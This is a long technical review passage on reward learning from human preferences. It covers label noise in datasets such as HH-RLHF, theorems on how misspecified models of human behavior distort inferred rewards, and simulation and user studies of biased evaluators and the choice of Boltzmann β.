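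How the errors arise also matters when comparing experiments. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* used random noise that reversed about a third of the labels, slightly more than Wu's 30 percent. But the noise followed the Bradley-Terry model, so it mostly affected near-ties, where errors are harmless. The paper predicts that the best achievable reward grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels. For the smallest reward models, this curve explained 99.2 percent of the variation without noise and 95.1 percent with it.

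### Noise in graded labels

Some datasets record how much better one answer is, not just which one is better. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested label noise on one of these, HelpSteer2, whose labels run from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). Their reward model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, learned the boundaries between the seven levels along with the scores. They added two kinds of noise and measured average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Accuracy was 84.3 percent without added noise.

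| Labels affected | Moved one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

A label drawn at random from the seven levels falls on the wrong side of zero only three times in seven, so randomly replacing half of the labels reverses about 21 percent of the preferences, and replacing three quarters reverses about 32 percent. The results therefore agree with those of the flip experiments better than the percentages in the table suggest.

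Afsharrad and colleagues call the one-level moves "systematic shift noise" and credit the learned boundaries with absorbing systematic biases. But their procedure moves each affected label up or down with equal probability. Except at the ends of the scale, these moves average to zero, so they aren't a systematic bias in the sense used here. A one-level move also can't reverse a preference. It can turn "slightly better" into a tie, but not into "slightly worse". To test a systematic bias, they would have had to move the labels in a consistent direction, such as toward the longer answer.

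### How many labels are wrong to begin with

All these experiments add errors to datasets that already contain some. If 25 percent of a dataset's labels are wrong at random and an experimenter flips 30 percent at random, the total error rate is 40 percent, because some flips correct existing errors. A model that tolerates the added flips is therefore more robust than the flip rate suggests. But nobody knows the initial error rate, because preference datasets have no verified labels to check against.

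Disagreement between evaluators gives a rough estimate of the label error rate. Wang and colleagues cite an agreement rate of about 63 percent between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and about 73 percent among OpenAI's labelers. If every pair had a right answer and both evaluators made independent errors at the same rate, the error rates would be about 25 and 16 percent. Wu infers an error rate of only 10 to 15 percent from the 63 percent agreement. All of these estimates count differences of taste as errors.

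Another approach is to use reward models to check the labels. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order. For about a quarter of the pairs, the models on average scored the rejected answer higher. To test whether these scores identified wrong labels, they had GPT-4 label a separate set of pairs. Its labels matched the originals for 96 percent of the 500 pairs where the models' scores most favored the chosen answer, but for only 16 percent of the 500 where the scores most favored the rejected one. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the labels that conflicted with a model's judgments, which made up 25 percent of HH-RLHF and 20 percent of a dataset of Reddit summaries. Policies trained on the changed labels did better in both cases, which suggests that the reversals corrected more errors than they introduced.

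Some labels with an average score difference near zero are neither right nor wrong. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a user wants help setting up a running routine. One reply asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of program the user wants. The models' average score difference for this pair was 0.0027. Voting also can't expose a widely shared bias. If most evaluators prefer long answers, the models may vote against the labels of the few careful evaluators who chose a better short one.

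The highest estimate of label error in HH-RLHF comes from Pan and colleagues, who used Cleanlab to flag 39 percent of the dataset (125,334 of 321,600 samples). That total is exactly twice the number of pairs in Wu's training set, so Cleanlab appears to have checked each answer separately. But "rejected" in HH-RLHF only means that the other answer was better. If an evaluator rejects a good answer in favor of an excellent one, a program that checks only the good answer may flag a correct label.

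The other datasets fit this explanation. SHP, which had the largest share of flagged labels, also records people's choices between answers. Cleanlab flagged only 3.6 percent of HelpSteer and 6.1 percent of UltraFeedback, where each answer has its own rating. The gap may reflect the type of label more than how careful the evaluators were.

A low number of flags doesn't prove that the labels are accurate either. Wu recounts that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback went unnoticed for months until people inspected the data by hand. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half the examples.

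### The same error rate with a direction

The flip experiments suggest that, with enough data, a reward model can still rank most ordinary answers usefully when 20 or 30 percent of its labels are wrong at random. This conclusion is limited to errors that favor no feature of the answers, because a random number generator chose which labels to reverse.

Suppose a dataset contains pairs of equally good answers that differ in length, and the longer one wins half the time. Flipping 10 percent of the labels at random leaves that split unchanged, but flipping the same number only in favor of the longer answer raises its share of wins to 60 percent and gives the reward model a length bonus of log(60/40), or 0.41.

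Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on HH-RLHF using DPO and several other methods. In one version they flipped labels at random, and in the other they flipped them according to length so that the errors favored shorter answers. They measured how often the trained model's implied scores ranked the preferred answer first.

The results suggest that a correction designed for random noise can fail when errors are systematic. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) tested Dr. DPO, a version of DPO built to resist label noise. With 40 percent of labels flipped at random, Dr. DPO had an accuracy of 58.8 percent, compared with 55.2 percent for ordinary DPO. In the experiment by Cho and colleagues, however, it did worse than ordinary DPO once length-dependent flips reached 20 percent. That experiment used one small model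 and one dataset, and a policy's implied scores may not behave like those of a separate reward model.

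## How far can a slightly wrong model of the evaluator mislead reward learning?

The flip experiments measure the damage from particular label errors, but they don't show whether a nearly correct model of the evaluator is enough to learn a nearly correct reward. This matters because no realistic model of human behavior will ever be completely accurate, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Most of the theory concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a person's reward from what the person does. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are cautiously optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, while Skalse and Abate are pessimistic. Both papers support their positions with theorems.

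### A tiny error that reverses the answer

Hong and colleagues describe the reward with one or more numbers, θ. They fit θ by maximum likelihood under an assumed model of behavior, usually Boltzmann rationality. They measure the error in the behavior model as the KL divergence between the true and assumed action probabilities, and the error in the reward as the squared distance between the inferred and true θ.

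Their negative theorem applies to actions on a continuous scale, such as how hard to press a pedal. It holds for any assumed model, any set of recorded actions and any limit on the KL divergence, however small. There is always a possible person who stays within that limit in every situation and whose most likely actions are the recorded ones, but the squared error in that person's inferred θ is more than half the largest possible.

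In an example adapted from the appendix of Hong and colleagues' paper, a person picks a number a between 0 and 1 and gets a reward of a^θ × (1 − a)^(1−θ). High numbers earn the highest reward when θ is near 1, and low numbers do when θ is near 0. The developer sees one choice, 0.99, and assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. (The paper uses a choice of 1, but its formula gives that choice a reward of 0 for every θ.) Under the developer's assumption, the probability density at 0.99 is 1.57 if θ is near 1 and 0.59 if θ is near 0, so the developer infers that θ is near 1.

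The real person fits the developer's model with one exception. When θ is below 0.001, a tiny interval around 0.99 becomes a billion times more attractive. If the interval is a trillionth wide, the person then picks a number inside it about 6 times in 10,000, and the KL divergence is only about 0.012. But the density at 0.99 for θ near 0 is about 590 million, so anyone who knew about the exception and saw the person choose 0.99 would infer that θ is near 0, the opposite of the developer's conclusion. Narrowing the interval can make the KL divergence arbitrarily small.

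Hong and colleagues call this construction adversarial and think it unlikely in practice. It starts from the data and then invents a person whose behavior makes the developer wrong. That person's quirk affects exactly the recorded number and does not affect 0.98. If the developer recorded a thousand choices, almost all of them would be ordinary, which would point to θ near 0.

The trick doesn't work on preference labels, because a choice between two answers contains no tiny intervals. When answer A is better by one unit, making B equally likely to win takes a bias with a KL divergence of at least 0.12. When A is better by only 0.1, about 0.001 is enough. A small error in the model can therefore reverse a near-tie but not a clear preference.

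### A condition that limits the damage

The positive theorem assumes that behavior is strongly log-concave in θ. This means that if one plots the logarithm of an action's probability against θ, the curve bends downward everywhere, with a curvature of at least c. Then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The average covers the situations the person actually encounters, at the true θ. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the error, so improving the behavior model always tightens the guarantee.

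Hong and colleagues illustrate the condition with ice cream. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them prefer vanilla. Let θ be how much more rewarding chocolate is than vanilla. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-probability of choosing chocolate is −0.69 when θ is 0, −0.31 when it is 1 and −0.13 when it is 2. The log-probability rises by less each time, so its curve bends downward.

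With unlimited data, maximum likelihood picks the θ at the peak of the average log-probability curve. The true θ sits below that peak by at most the KL divergence. If the curve has curvature of at least c, a point at distance d from the peak lies at least (c/2)d² below it. For the true θ, d² therefore can't exceed 2/c times the divergence, which explains the limit. On a nearly flat curve, a point could be far from the peak and only slightly lower. This argument needs log-concavity only in the assumed model, although Hong and colleagues require it of the true behavior too. When the number of labels is limited, random scatter adds error on top of the limit.

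For a single pair of answers, the curvature is 0.25 when they are equally good and 0.045 when they differ by 3, so 2/c is about 44 if no difference exceeds 3. The table applies the theorem to two of the evaluators from the earlier example, where A is better by one unit.

| Evaluator | KL divergence | Limit on squared error | Actual squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips 20% of labels at random | 0.020 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
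| Favors length, A is 2 units shorter | 0.31 | 13.7 | 2.6 |

The theorem covers both evaluators because it depends on the size of the model's error, not on whether the error is noise or bias. But the developer can't compute the limit, because the divergence compares true and assumed behavior at the true reward, which the developer is still trying to learn. The length-biased labels fit perfectly at the inferred reward, so checking the fit there doesn't reveal the model's error.

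Log-concavity can fail in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a 3-by-3 grid in which going up from the center is worth θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger. Going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10. Someone who goes up could have a low θ or a high one, and a small error in the model could switch the inference from one to the other. The condition also fails for the formula that Christiano and colleagues used. That formula allows for random replies, so the log-probability curve of a wrong label levels off instead of continuing to bend downward. Allowing for random replies is sensible, so a model that fails the condition isn't necessarily bad, but it loses the guarantee. Hong and colleagues warn that a developer who relies on the guarantee anyway could get a catastrophically wrong reward without knowing it.

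### Tests with simulated and human demonstrators

Hong and colleagues also derived limits on the KL divergence for two specific biases, false beliefs about how actions affect the world and myopia, which they model as a discount factor that is too low. A discount factor of 0.98 means that a reward one step later counts for 98 percent as much. Both limits are proportional to the size of the bias, but the multiplier can be very large. For their test tasks, with five possible moves, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, the multiplier for false beliefs is 75,000. A total error of 0.01 in the believed probabilities of an action's outcomes then gives a limit of 750, which is too high to be useful, so experiments are needed to find out how well reward learning works in practice.

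The first tests used three small gridworlds. A simulated person could walk to a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, while avoiding lava. Each move had a 30 percent chance of going in an unintended direction. Some simulated people underestimated this chance (an illusion of control) and took dangerous routes to the goal. Others were myopic and settled for the waypoint. The program assumed neither bias and had to infer the goal's value. In all three gridworlds, a small KL divergence came with a small reward error, and the error grew less than proportionally as the divergence rose.

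The next tests used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The program had to infer the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 observed actions. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines pushed the craft sideways, and others had not finished learning the game. The results followed the same pattern as the earlier tests. Skalse and Abate cite earlier simulations by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behavior also caused large errors in the inferred reward, and these errors shrank as the models improved.

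The result for unfinished learners may not extend to all learners. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves bounds on the reward error when the learner is Boltzmann-rational. But if we know only that the learner's average regret goes to zero, its behavior may reveal which action it prefers but not how it values the others.

For the human test, ten people played a version of Lunar Lander with simpler controls. Hong and colleagues trained one policy to imitate the players' combined games. This policy tended to crash before it had moved far enough sideways, because the players didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers then mixed the imitation policy with a near-optimal one to make a series of assumed models, from fully near-optimal to fully human. The error in the inferred position of the pad shrank as the model became more human.

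This is encouraging, but weaker than a test on ten individuals. Pooling the games averages away quirks that only one player had, but a program that learns from a single person has to cope with them. The mixtures also move in a straight line toward the right answer, whereas a researcher trying to improve a model of human behavior doesn't know which direction that is. And in every test the program inferred only one number, while a reward model for language has millions or billions of parameters.

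### Which errors each behavior model tolerates

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines which errors in the behavior model leave the inferred reward equivalent to the true one, given unlimited data. It covers the three most common models, which assume that people act optimally, that they are Boltzmann-rational, or that they maximize reward plus a bonus for acting randomly (maximal causal entropy).

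| Assumed model | Errors that leave the ranking of all policies correct | Errors that leave the best policy correct |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | A wrong β | Any behavior in which the best actions remain the most likely |
| Maximal causal entropy | A wrong weight on the bonus | No simple description |

The Boltzmann-rational model is therefore the most robust of the three. It works when the evaluator makes careless errors but is still most likely to choose the best action, and it fails when a bias makes a worse action the most likely choice.

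None of the models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose two people decline a training course. One would gain nothing from it, while the other would find it grueling but benefit later.

| Person | Reward now | Reward one step later | Value at 0.98 | Value at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would gain nothing | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Would benefit later | −197 | 200 | −1 | 1 |

Both people have a discount factor of 0.98, so they value the course equally and behave identically. A program that assumes 0.99 can't tell them apart, and if it infers that the course is worth −1 to both, it is wrong about the person who would benefit. An error of 0.001 in the discount factor causes the same mistake if the rewards are −1,979 and 2,000.

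A model with a slightly wrong discount factor is not guaranteed to give even a similar ranking of policies, as Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Two years earlier, they had expected that it would. They measure the difference between two reward functions by removing everything that has no effect on how policies rank, rescaling what is left to the same size, and taking half the distance between the results. On this scale, called STARC, 0 means that the two functions rank all policies identically, 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders, and 0.5 means that they are roughly unrelated. For almost any model that discounts in the usual way, an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can produce a distance of at least 0.5.

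The same holds for errors about what actions do. In one of their examples, a person moves around a slippery grid, where trying to go right moves them straight right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each outcome averages 1, and so does a reward of −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. The two reward functions therefore produce the same behavior on this grid, but on a grid without slipping, the first rewards going right and the second penalizes it.

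### Why the conclusions differ

The theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about the reward. Hong and colleagues assume that only one value of θ fits the data best and that the log-probability curve bends downward in every direction (strong log-concavity). The example of the two people who decline the course violates both assumptions, because many combinations of present and future reward explain their behavior equally well. The curve is flat along those combinations, so c is zero and Hong and colleagues' theorem gives no limit. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have this ambiguity and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether strong log-concavity typically holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity but set it aside as a separate problem.

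The distance measures also differ in which errors they treat as large. The table shows two ways to get the difference between two options wrong.

| True difference | Inferred difference | Squared error | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 81 | 0 |
| 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.0004 | 1 |

Squared error penalizes the harmless mistake in the top row, where the better option still wins. STARC treats the reversal in the bottom row as a complete failure, although acting on it loses only 0.01. That is too strict if the difference is small because the person barely cares which option they get. But an important difference can also look tiny when people can't judge it, because β sets the scale of inferred rewards. For example, evaluators without medical training might choose almost at random between a safe and a dangerous answer about drug doses.

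Finally, Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every possible reward function, so a single counterexample breaks it. They acknowledge that a model could fail this test and still work for most rewards. Ruling out some rewards in advance can help. In the course example, a cap on the size of rewards would prevent a very small discount error from reversing a clear preference. But the developer must be sure that the true reward hasn't been ruled out. Learning the behavior model and the reward from the same data doesn't solve the problem either, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to separate them.

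The optimistic result is the better guide for a task with a few unknown quantities and rewards of known size. A large reward model is closer to the pessimistic case, because its training data barely constrain many of its possible scores.

### Preference comparisons

When evaluators compare whole answers, the Bradley-Terry model needs no discount factor and no model of what actions do, so two of the most damaging errors don't arise. But when preferences are strong, a small error in one learned preference can greatly change the model's other predictions. In *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) consider three answers, X, Y and Z. In the labels, X beats Z 99 percent of the time, and Z beats Y 2 percent of the time. A reward model that learns 98.01 percent for X against Z will predict that X and Y are about equally good.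 One that learns 99.99 percent will predict that X beats Y 99.5 percent of the time, according to the Bradley-Terry formula (the paper prints 96 percent).

The cause is the small curvature at extreme probabilities. At 99.99 percent the curvature is only 0.0001, so 2/c is about 20,000 and Hong and colleagues' theorem allows a large reward error for a tiny KL divergence. Even random slips matter at such probabilities. If X actually beats Z 99.99 percent of the time and evaluators press the wrong button once in a hundred comparisons, the predicted chance that X beats Y falls from 99.5 to 75 percent. X still ranks above Y, but the error would badly mislead a developer who needs accurate probabilities.

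The logistic function may itself be wrong. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, warns that assuming the wrong function can bias the inferred rewards and the resulting policy, and proves guarantees for methods that don't require the function to be known. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) tested this error on control tasks. The simulated evaluators' choice probabilities rose linearly with the reward difference, while most of the training methods assumed a logistic curve. Most of these methods performed significantly worse than before, but a method that used only which option was preferred, not how strongly, did about as well. A wrong curve can therefore do harm even when it agrees with the true one about which of two options is better.

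Other recent theory is closer to the optimism of Hong and colleagues. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies learning from comparisons of action sequences when the program can't observe everything and its model of the environment is slightly wrong. If the reward is linear in known features, the wrong model adds a separate error term to the reward estimate. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) gives several sources of feedback a total budget for departing from the true preferences. It proves an upper limit on regret and a lower limit that no algorithm can beat, and both grow with the budget at the same rate. To use such a result, a developer would need to know the evaluators' total departure from the true preferences, which can't be determined from preference labels alone.

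## What do simulations and user studies with biased evaluators show?

Theorems about reward learning describe what could happen with some possible person. To learn what happens with biases that psychologists have documented, researchers need to know the true reward, which is easiest when they simulate the person. Two such studies seem to conflict. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that treating a biased person as noisy can be worse than learning nothing. Ghosal and colleagues found that the noise model helps even with biased people, provided that the developer first measures how noisy they are. The papers share an author, Anca Dragan, and the second takes its simulated biases from the first.

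### Biases as changes to a planning equation

Chan and colleagues use simulations because experimenters can't choose which biases a real person has, and can't check an inferred reward against the person's true reward. Experimenters would have to learn the true reward from behavior or statements, which the same biases may distort.

A perfectly rational planner gives each position a value V:

V(position) = the maximum over actions of the expected [reward + γ × V(next position)]

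Here γ is the discount factor. Chan and colleagues created each bias by changing one part of this equation.

| Bias | Change to the equation | Effect on the simulated person |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | A softer maximum | Usually picks the best action, but not always |
| Illusion of control | Distorted outcome probabilities | Overestimates (or underestimates) their control over events |
| Optimism or pessimism | Probabilities tilted toward good or bad outcomes | Expects to be lucky or unlucky |
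| Prospect bias | Compressed rewards, with a separate weight for losses | Barely distinguishes large gains from very large ones |
| Extremal bias | The largest reward in place of the sum | Judges a route by its best moment |
| Myopia | A lower γ, or only a few steps of planning | Ignores distant rewards |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Discounting that is steep at first and then shallow | Strongly prefers rewards that come now |

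The first tests used 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten positions and two actions. Three positions carried rewards with four possible values each, which made 64 candidate reward functions. A program took up to 30 observed actions as input and used Bayes' rule to give each candidate a probability. Its score was the log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function. A perfect program scores 0, and there is no upper limit. A program that learns nothing gives every candidate a probability of 1/64 and scores 4.16.

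When the program knew the person's exact bias, it often learned more from a biased person than from a rational one. This happened for at least one setting of every bias except prospect bias. Rational people with different rewards often behave identically, and a bias can make their behavior differ. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars however much they valued speed. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake if they valued speed enough. With four candidate rewards, learning nothing gives a log loss of 1.39. The program's log loss was 1.38 after watching the seven-step driver and 0.69 after watching the three-step driver.

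This benefit depends on modeling the person correctly. When Chan and colleagues had the program treat every biased person as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, log loss rose so much that the program could do worse than one that learned nothing. The choice of model affected log loss far more than the person's particular bias did. The driving simulation gave a similar result.

The model of the bias didn't have to be exact. In many cases, a program given the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one using the noise model. So did a program that assumed the wrong one of the two forms of myopia in the table. This is encouraging because a developer may know that people are shortsighted without knowing how far ahead they look.

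But in the small problems, the program could compute exactly what each biased person would do, which is impossible in most realistic tasks. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) tried to learn the bias from data, using an approximate planner that could be trained like a neural network. Learning the bias could improve the inferred reward, but switching from exact to approximate planning worsened it by much more.

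### A shortsighted person at a fork

Chan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid that has one reward at the top and one at the bottom. Each is worth 0 to 4 points, so there are 25 candidate reward functions. In a simplified version, the top reward is worth 4 and the bottom one 1. A person who plans four steps ahead starts three steps from the bottom reward and six from the top one. The top reward is too far away for the person to plan for, so they walk to the bottom one.

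A program that uses the noise model treats the walk as a choice between the two rewards. It gives the walk probability σ(β(bottom − top)), which is σ(−3β) for the true rewards. These probabilities add up to 12.5 over all 25 candidates for any β, because the probabilities for each candidate and its mirror image add up to 1. The probability of the true rewards after the walk is therefore σ(−3β)/12.5.

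| Program's model of the person | Probability given to the true rewards | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (learns nothing) | 4% | 3.22 |
| Noise, β = 0.1 | 3.4% | 3.38 |
| Noise, β = 1 | 0.38% | 5.57 |
| Noise, β = 10 | 1 in 130 trillion | 32.5 |
| Plans four steps ahead | 5% | 3.00 |

With β = 10, the program assigns a probability close to 1 to the bottom reward being at least as good as the top one. The correct model implies only that the bottom reward is worth something, which rules out five candidates.

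After this one walk, every program that learns anything estimates a higher value for the bottom reward. A program that acts on this estimate gets 1 point instead of 4, so its regret is the same whether its log loss is 3 or 32.

Now suppose the same person starts two steps from both rewards, sees both, and walks to the top one. With the correct model, the program infers that the top reward is probably better and that the person missed it the first time. With the noise model, the two walks count as contradictory evidence of equal weight. For any β above zero, the program then estimates the same value for both rewards, so it chooses at random and loses 1.5 points on average. Lowering β reduces the false confidence, but no value of β lets the program distinguish a reward the person didn't want from one the person didn't see.

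### Measuring β before learning the reward

Ghosal and colleagues kept the noise model and measured β in a calibration phase, where the program is given the reward that the person is pursuing. This is essential because behavior alone isn't enough to separate a person's reward from their irrationality, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018).

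The tests used a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colors, where a reward function gives each color a value. A simulated person gave five responses for each of four known rewards, and the program used these to fit β. The person then gave five responses for an unknown reward. Ghosal and colleagues compared this program with one that assumed β = 1 and another that had the correct model of the person. They measured regret on a scale where 0 means doing as well as with the true reward and 1 means doing no better than acting at random.

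When the simulated people were noisy but unbiased, the fitted program did about as well as the program given the correct model. The program that fixed β at 1 did much worse with people who were noisier than that value implies. Calibration took only 20 responses, and the average error in β was about 0.05.

The biased people were myopic, extremal or optimistic, and they also made random errors with β = 1. With demonstrations, fitting β lowered regret for myopia and extremal bias. It made no difference for optimism, where regret rose with the strength of the bias. Even where fitting β helped, regret often remained much higher than with the correct model. With comparisons, fitting β helped substantially with myopia, but over a narrower range of settings. With stop commands, it helped only slightly.

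Ghosal and colleagues also simulated a person with two biases at once, myopia and extremal bias.

| Program's model | Regret | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, β = 1 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Noise, fitted β | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Correct biases | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Fitting removed about four fifths of the extra regret. The fitted and correct models differ by less than either standard error, so this test can't distinguish them.

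Calibrating β can help with a bias because it counts every departure from the best action as noise. A myopic person departs from the best action more often than random error alone would predict, so the fitted β is lower and the program infers less from each action. One bad choice is then less likely to outweigh several good ones. For optimistic people, the best-fitting β varied more from one reward to another, so a value fitted on the calibration tasks was less useful for a new reward.

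### Why overestimating β does more harm

Suppose a person makes ten choices between options that differ by one unit of reward and gets nine right. The best-fitting β is log 9, or about 2.2. A program starts with two equally likely hypotheses, the true reward and a rival under which all the options are equally good. The table shows what the program concludes with this β and with values ten times too low and ten times too high.

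| Assumed β | Odds after ten choices |
|---|---|
| 0.22 | 2.3 to 1 for the true reward |
| 2.2 | 40 to 1 for the true reward |
| 22 | 3.4 million to 1 against the true reward |

If β is set too low, the program learns slowly but in the right direction. If β is set too high, the program treats a mistake as having a probability of about 3 in 10 billion, so the one mistake outweighs the nine correct choices.

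Ghosal and colleagues explain this asymmetry with three propositions. According to one, if a person makes no mistakes, the true reward is among the best-fitting rewards for any assumed β, so a low β does no harm. The proof has a gap because it leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which also depends on the reward. If one candidate reward puts the chosen option ahead by 1 and another puts it ahead by 2, the second always fits better, even if the first is true. A weaker version is enough for the argument. If a person makes no mistakes, none of their choices looks like a mistake under the true reward, whatever β the program assumes.

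Another proposition is that the program becomes more confident as the assumed β rises. At β = 0, it keeps its starting beliefs whatever the person chooses. As β goes to infinity, it rules out every reward under which the person's choice wasn't the best available.

The remaining proposition limits how probable a mistake can be under the true reward. If a person picks an option that is worse than the best one by g, that probability is at most e^(−βg). With g = 1, the limit is 37 percent for β = 1 and 0.005 percent for β = 10. A single mistake can therefore make a program with a high β confident in the wrong reward.

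The simulation results were consistent with this. With myopic demonstrators, lowering the default β from 1 to 0.5 brought the results closer to those from the fitted β, and raising it to 5 made them worse. Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring toward a low β when a good estimate isn't available.

Underestimating β still causes problems. In the noise-only tests, a β that was too low hardly affected regret but increased the squared error of the inferred reward values. It can also lead a program to request the wrong kind of feedback. In one test, simulated people had a β of 10 for comparisons but only 0.1 for demonstrations, and a program that used 1 for both could not identify comparisons as the better source. Using the correct values to choose the questions improved the results considerably.

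### The user study

Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people aged 21 to 58, with an average age of 28, in sessions of about 45 minutes. The participants used the same kind of colored grid as the simulated people. The screen showed how many points each color was worth, and reaching the goal corner earned another 250. After practicing as long as they wanted, participants each gave five demonstrations for each of five reward functions, and then five comparisons for each, for a total of 350 responses across the group.

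The demonstrations were hard by design. Participants steered with the arrow keys while the game ran at six steps per second, and if they didn't press a key in time, their marker kept moving in its last direction. A path could have at most 25 steps. The comparisons were much easier. Participants saw traces of two finished paths and how long each had spent on every color, and they had no time limit for choosing.

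For each of the five reward functions, the program fitted β to the participant's responses for the other four and then tried to infer the one left out. This gave five trials per person, or 35 in total. Ghosal and colleagues compared the fitted β with β = 1 using paired t-tests.

| Feedback | Result of fitting β | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Better | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | No significant difference | 0.34 |
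| Program chooses between them | Much better | 0.0001 |

The participants' comparisons were close to optimal, which left little to gain from a better β.

The p-values probably overstate the evidence, because the 35 trials came from only seven people, and someone who is clumsy with the arrow keys will be clumsy in all five of their trials. If each person counted once, a simple test of how many people improved would give p = 0.016 if all seven did, but only 0.125 if six did. The benefit when the program chose the feedback is strong enough that it is unlikely to be chance, while the evidence that demonstrations alone helped is suggestive.

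The study also can't show that fitting β corrects a systematic bias in people. Time pressure causes many slips, the kind of error the noise model describes best. The participants pursued points on a screen, so the study didn't test whether a β from calibration tasks holds when people pursue their own goals. Ghosal and colleagues treat finding a practical way to measure β as an open problem.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

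The studies' results differ partly because they used different values of β. Chan and colleagues fixed it at 10, while Ghosal and colleagues compared a default of 1 with a fitted value. Ghosal and colleagues also tested a default of 5 and found that the noise model did worse as the assumed β rose, which is consistent with Chan and colleagues' result. This is the best-supported explanation because Ghosal and colleagues varied β directly.

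Log loss and regret also measure different things. Log loss has no upper limit, so a few confident errors can dominate an average. In the problems with 64 candidates, a program could be certain of the true reward in six trials out of seven and have a log loss of 30 in the seventh. Its average log loss would be 4.3, which is worse than if it had learned nothing, although its regret would be zero in the other six trials.

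The driving simulation shows that a reward's accuracy and its usefulness can differ widely. In it, Chan and colleagues ran a second inference method that was also given how far ahead the driver planned. They measured how closely the inferred reward weights matched the true ones (1 is a perfect match) and how well a car drove using the inferred weights (1 is optimal, and 0 is going straight ahead at constant speed).

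| Driver plans ahead | Match with true weights | Driving performance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The best match didn't give the best driving, and a very poor match still gave fairly good driving. A reward that scores badly on one measure can therefore be adequate on the other. Log loss matters more if a developer will combine the result with other evidence or use it in a new environment, while regret matters more if the system will act on the reward in familiar conditions.

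The two studies also differed in how randomly their biased people acted. Apart from the Boltzmann planner, Chan and colleagues' simulated people followed their distorted plans exactly, so they repeated the same mistake whenever the same situation recurred. Ghosal and colleagues added random errors with β = 1, which made the biased mistakes less consistent and the noise model partly correct.

When the person at the fork also makes random errors, the inferred rewards are less wrong but still wrong. Without random errors, ten trips from the first starting point all end at the bottom reward, and a program with β = 1 has a log loss of 31.6. With random errors at β = 1, about seven of the ten trips end there, and the log loss is 17.3. The best fit then puts the bottom reward ahead by 1 point instead of 4, the largest lead possible, but that reward is actually worse by 3.

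Neither study varies all three factors together, so how much each contributes is unknown. Their conclusions are more similar than they seem. Chan and colleagues find that the noise model performs much worse than a correct model of the bias. Ghosal and colleagues also find a large gap, but they emphasize how much fitting β improves on using a default value. Fitting β is therefore worthwhile for a developer who has no model of the bias, but it is not a substitute for having one.

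### Choice models tested on real preferences

In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants rated the behavior of simulated robots, and they often gave different ratings to behavior that had earned similar rewards. The paper's simulated ratings didn't vary in this way, because simulated people follow their equations exactly. The paper attributes the variation in participants' ratings to preferences that the programmed reward left out, but inconsistency or bias could produce the same pattern.

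Other studies therefore examine which model best describes real people's choices. The usual model for comparing two short clips of behavior adds up the rewards in each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead judge how good the decisions were. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall it hasn't hit yet, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, because the only penalty so far is for the scrape, but most people would probably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues' alternative, the regret model, measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best available ones. This differs from the regret of acting on a wrong reward, so "decision-quality model" is a clearer name here.

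They taught people the rules and rewards of a delivery game and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The table shows how well each model predicted these preferences. The last column converts the loss into the typical probability the model gave to the person's actual choice.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Sum of rewards | 0.62 | 54% |
| Decision quality | 0.57 | 57% |

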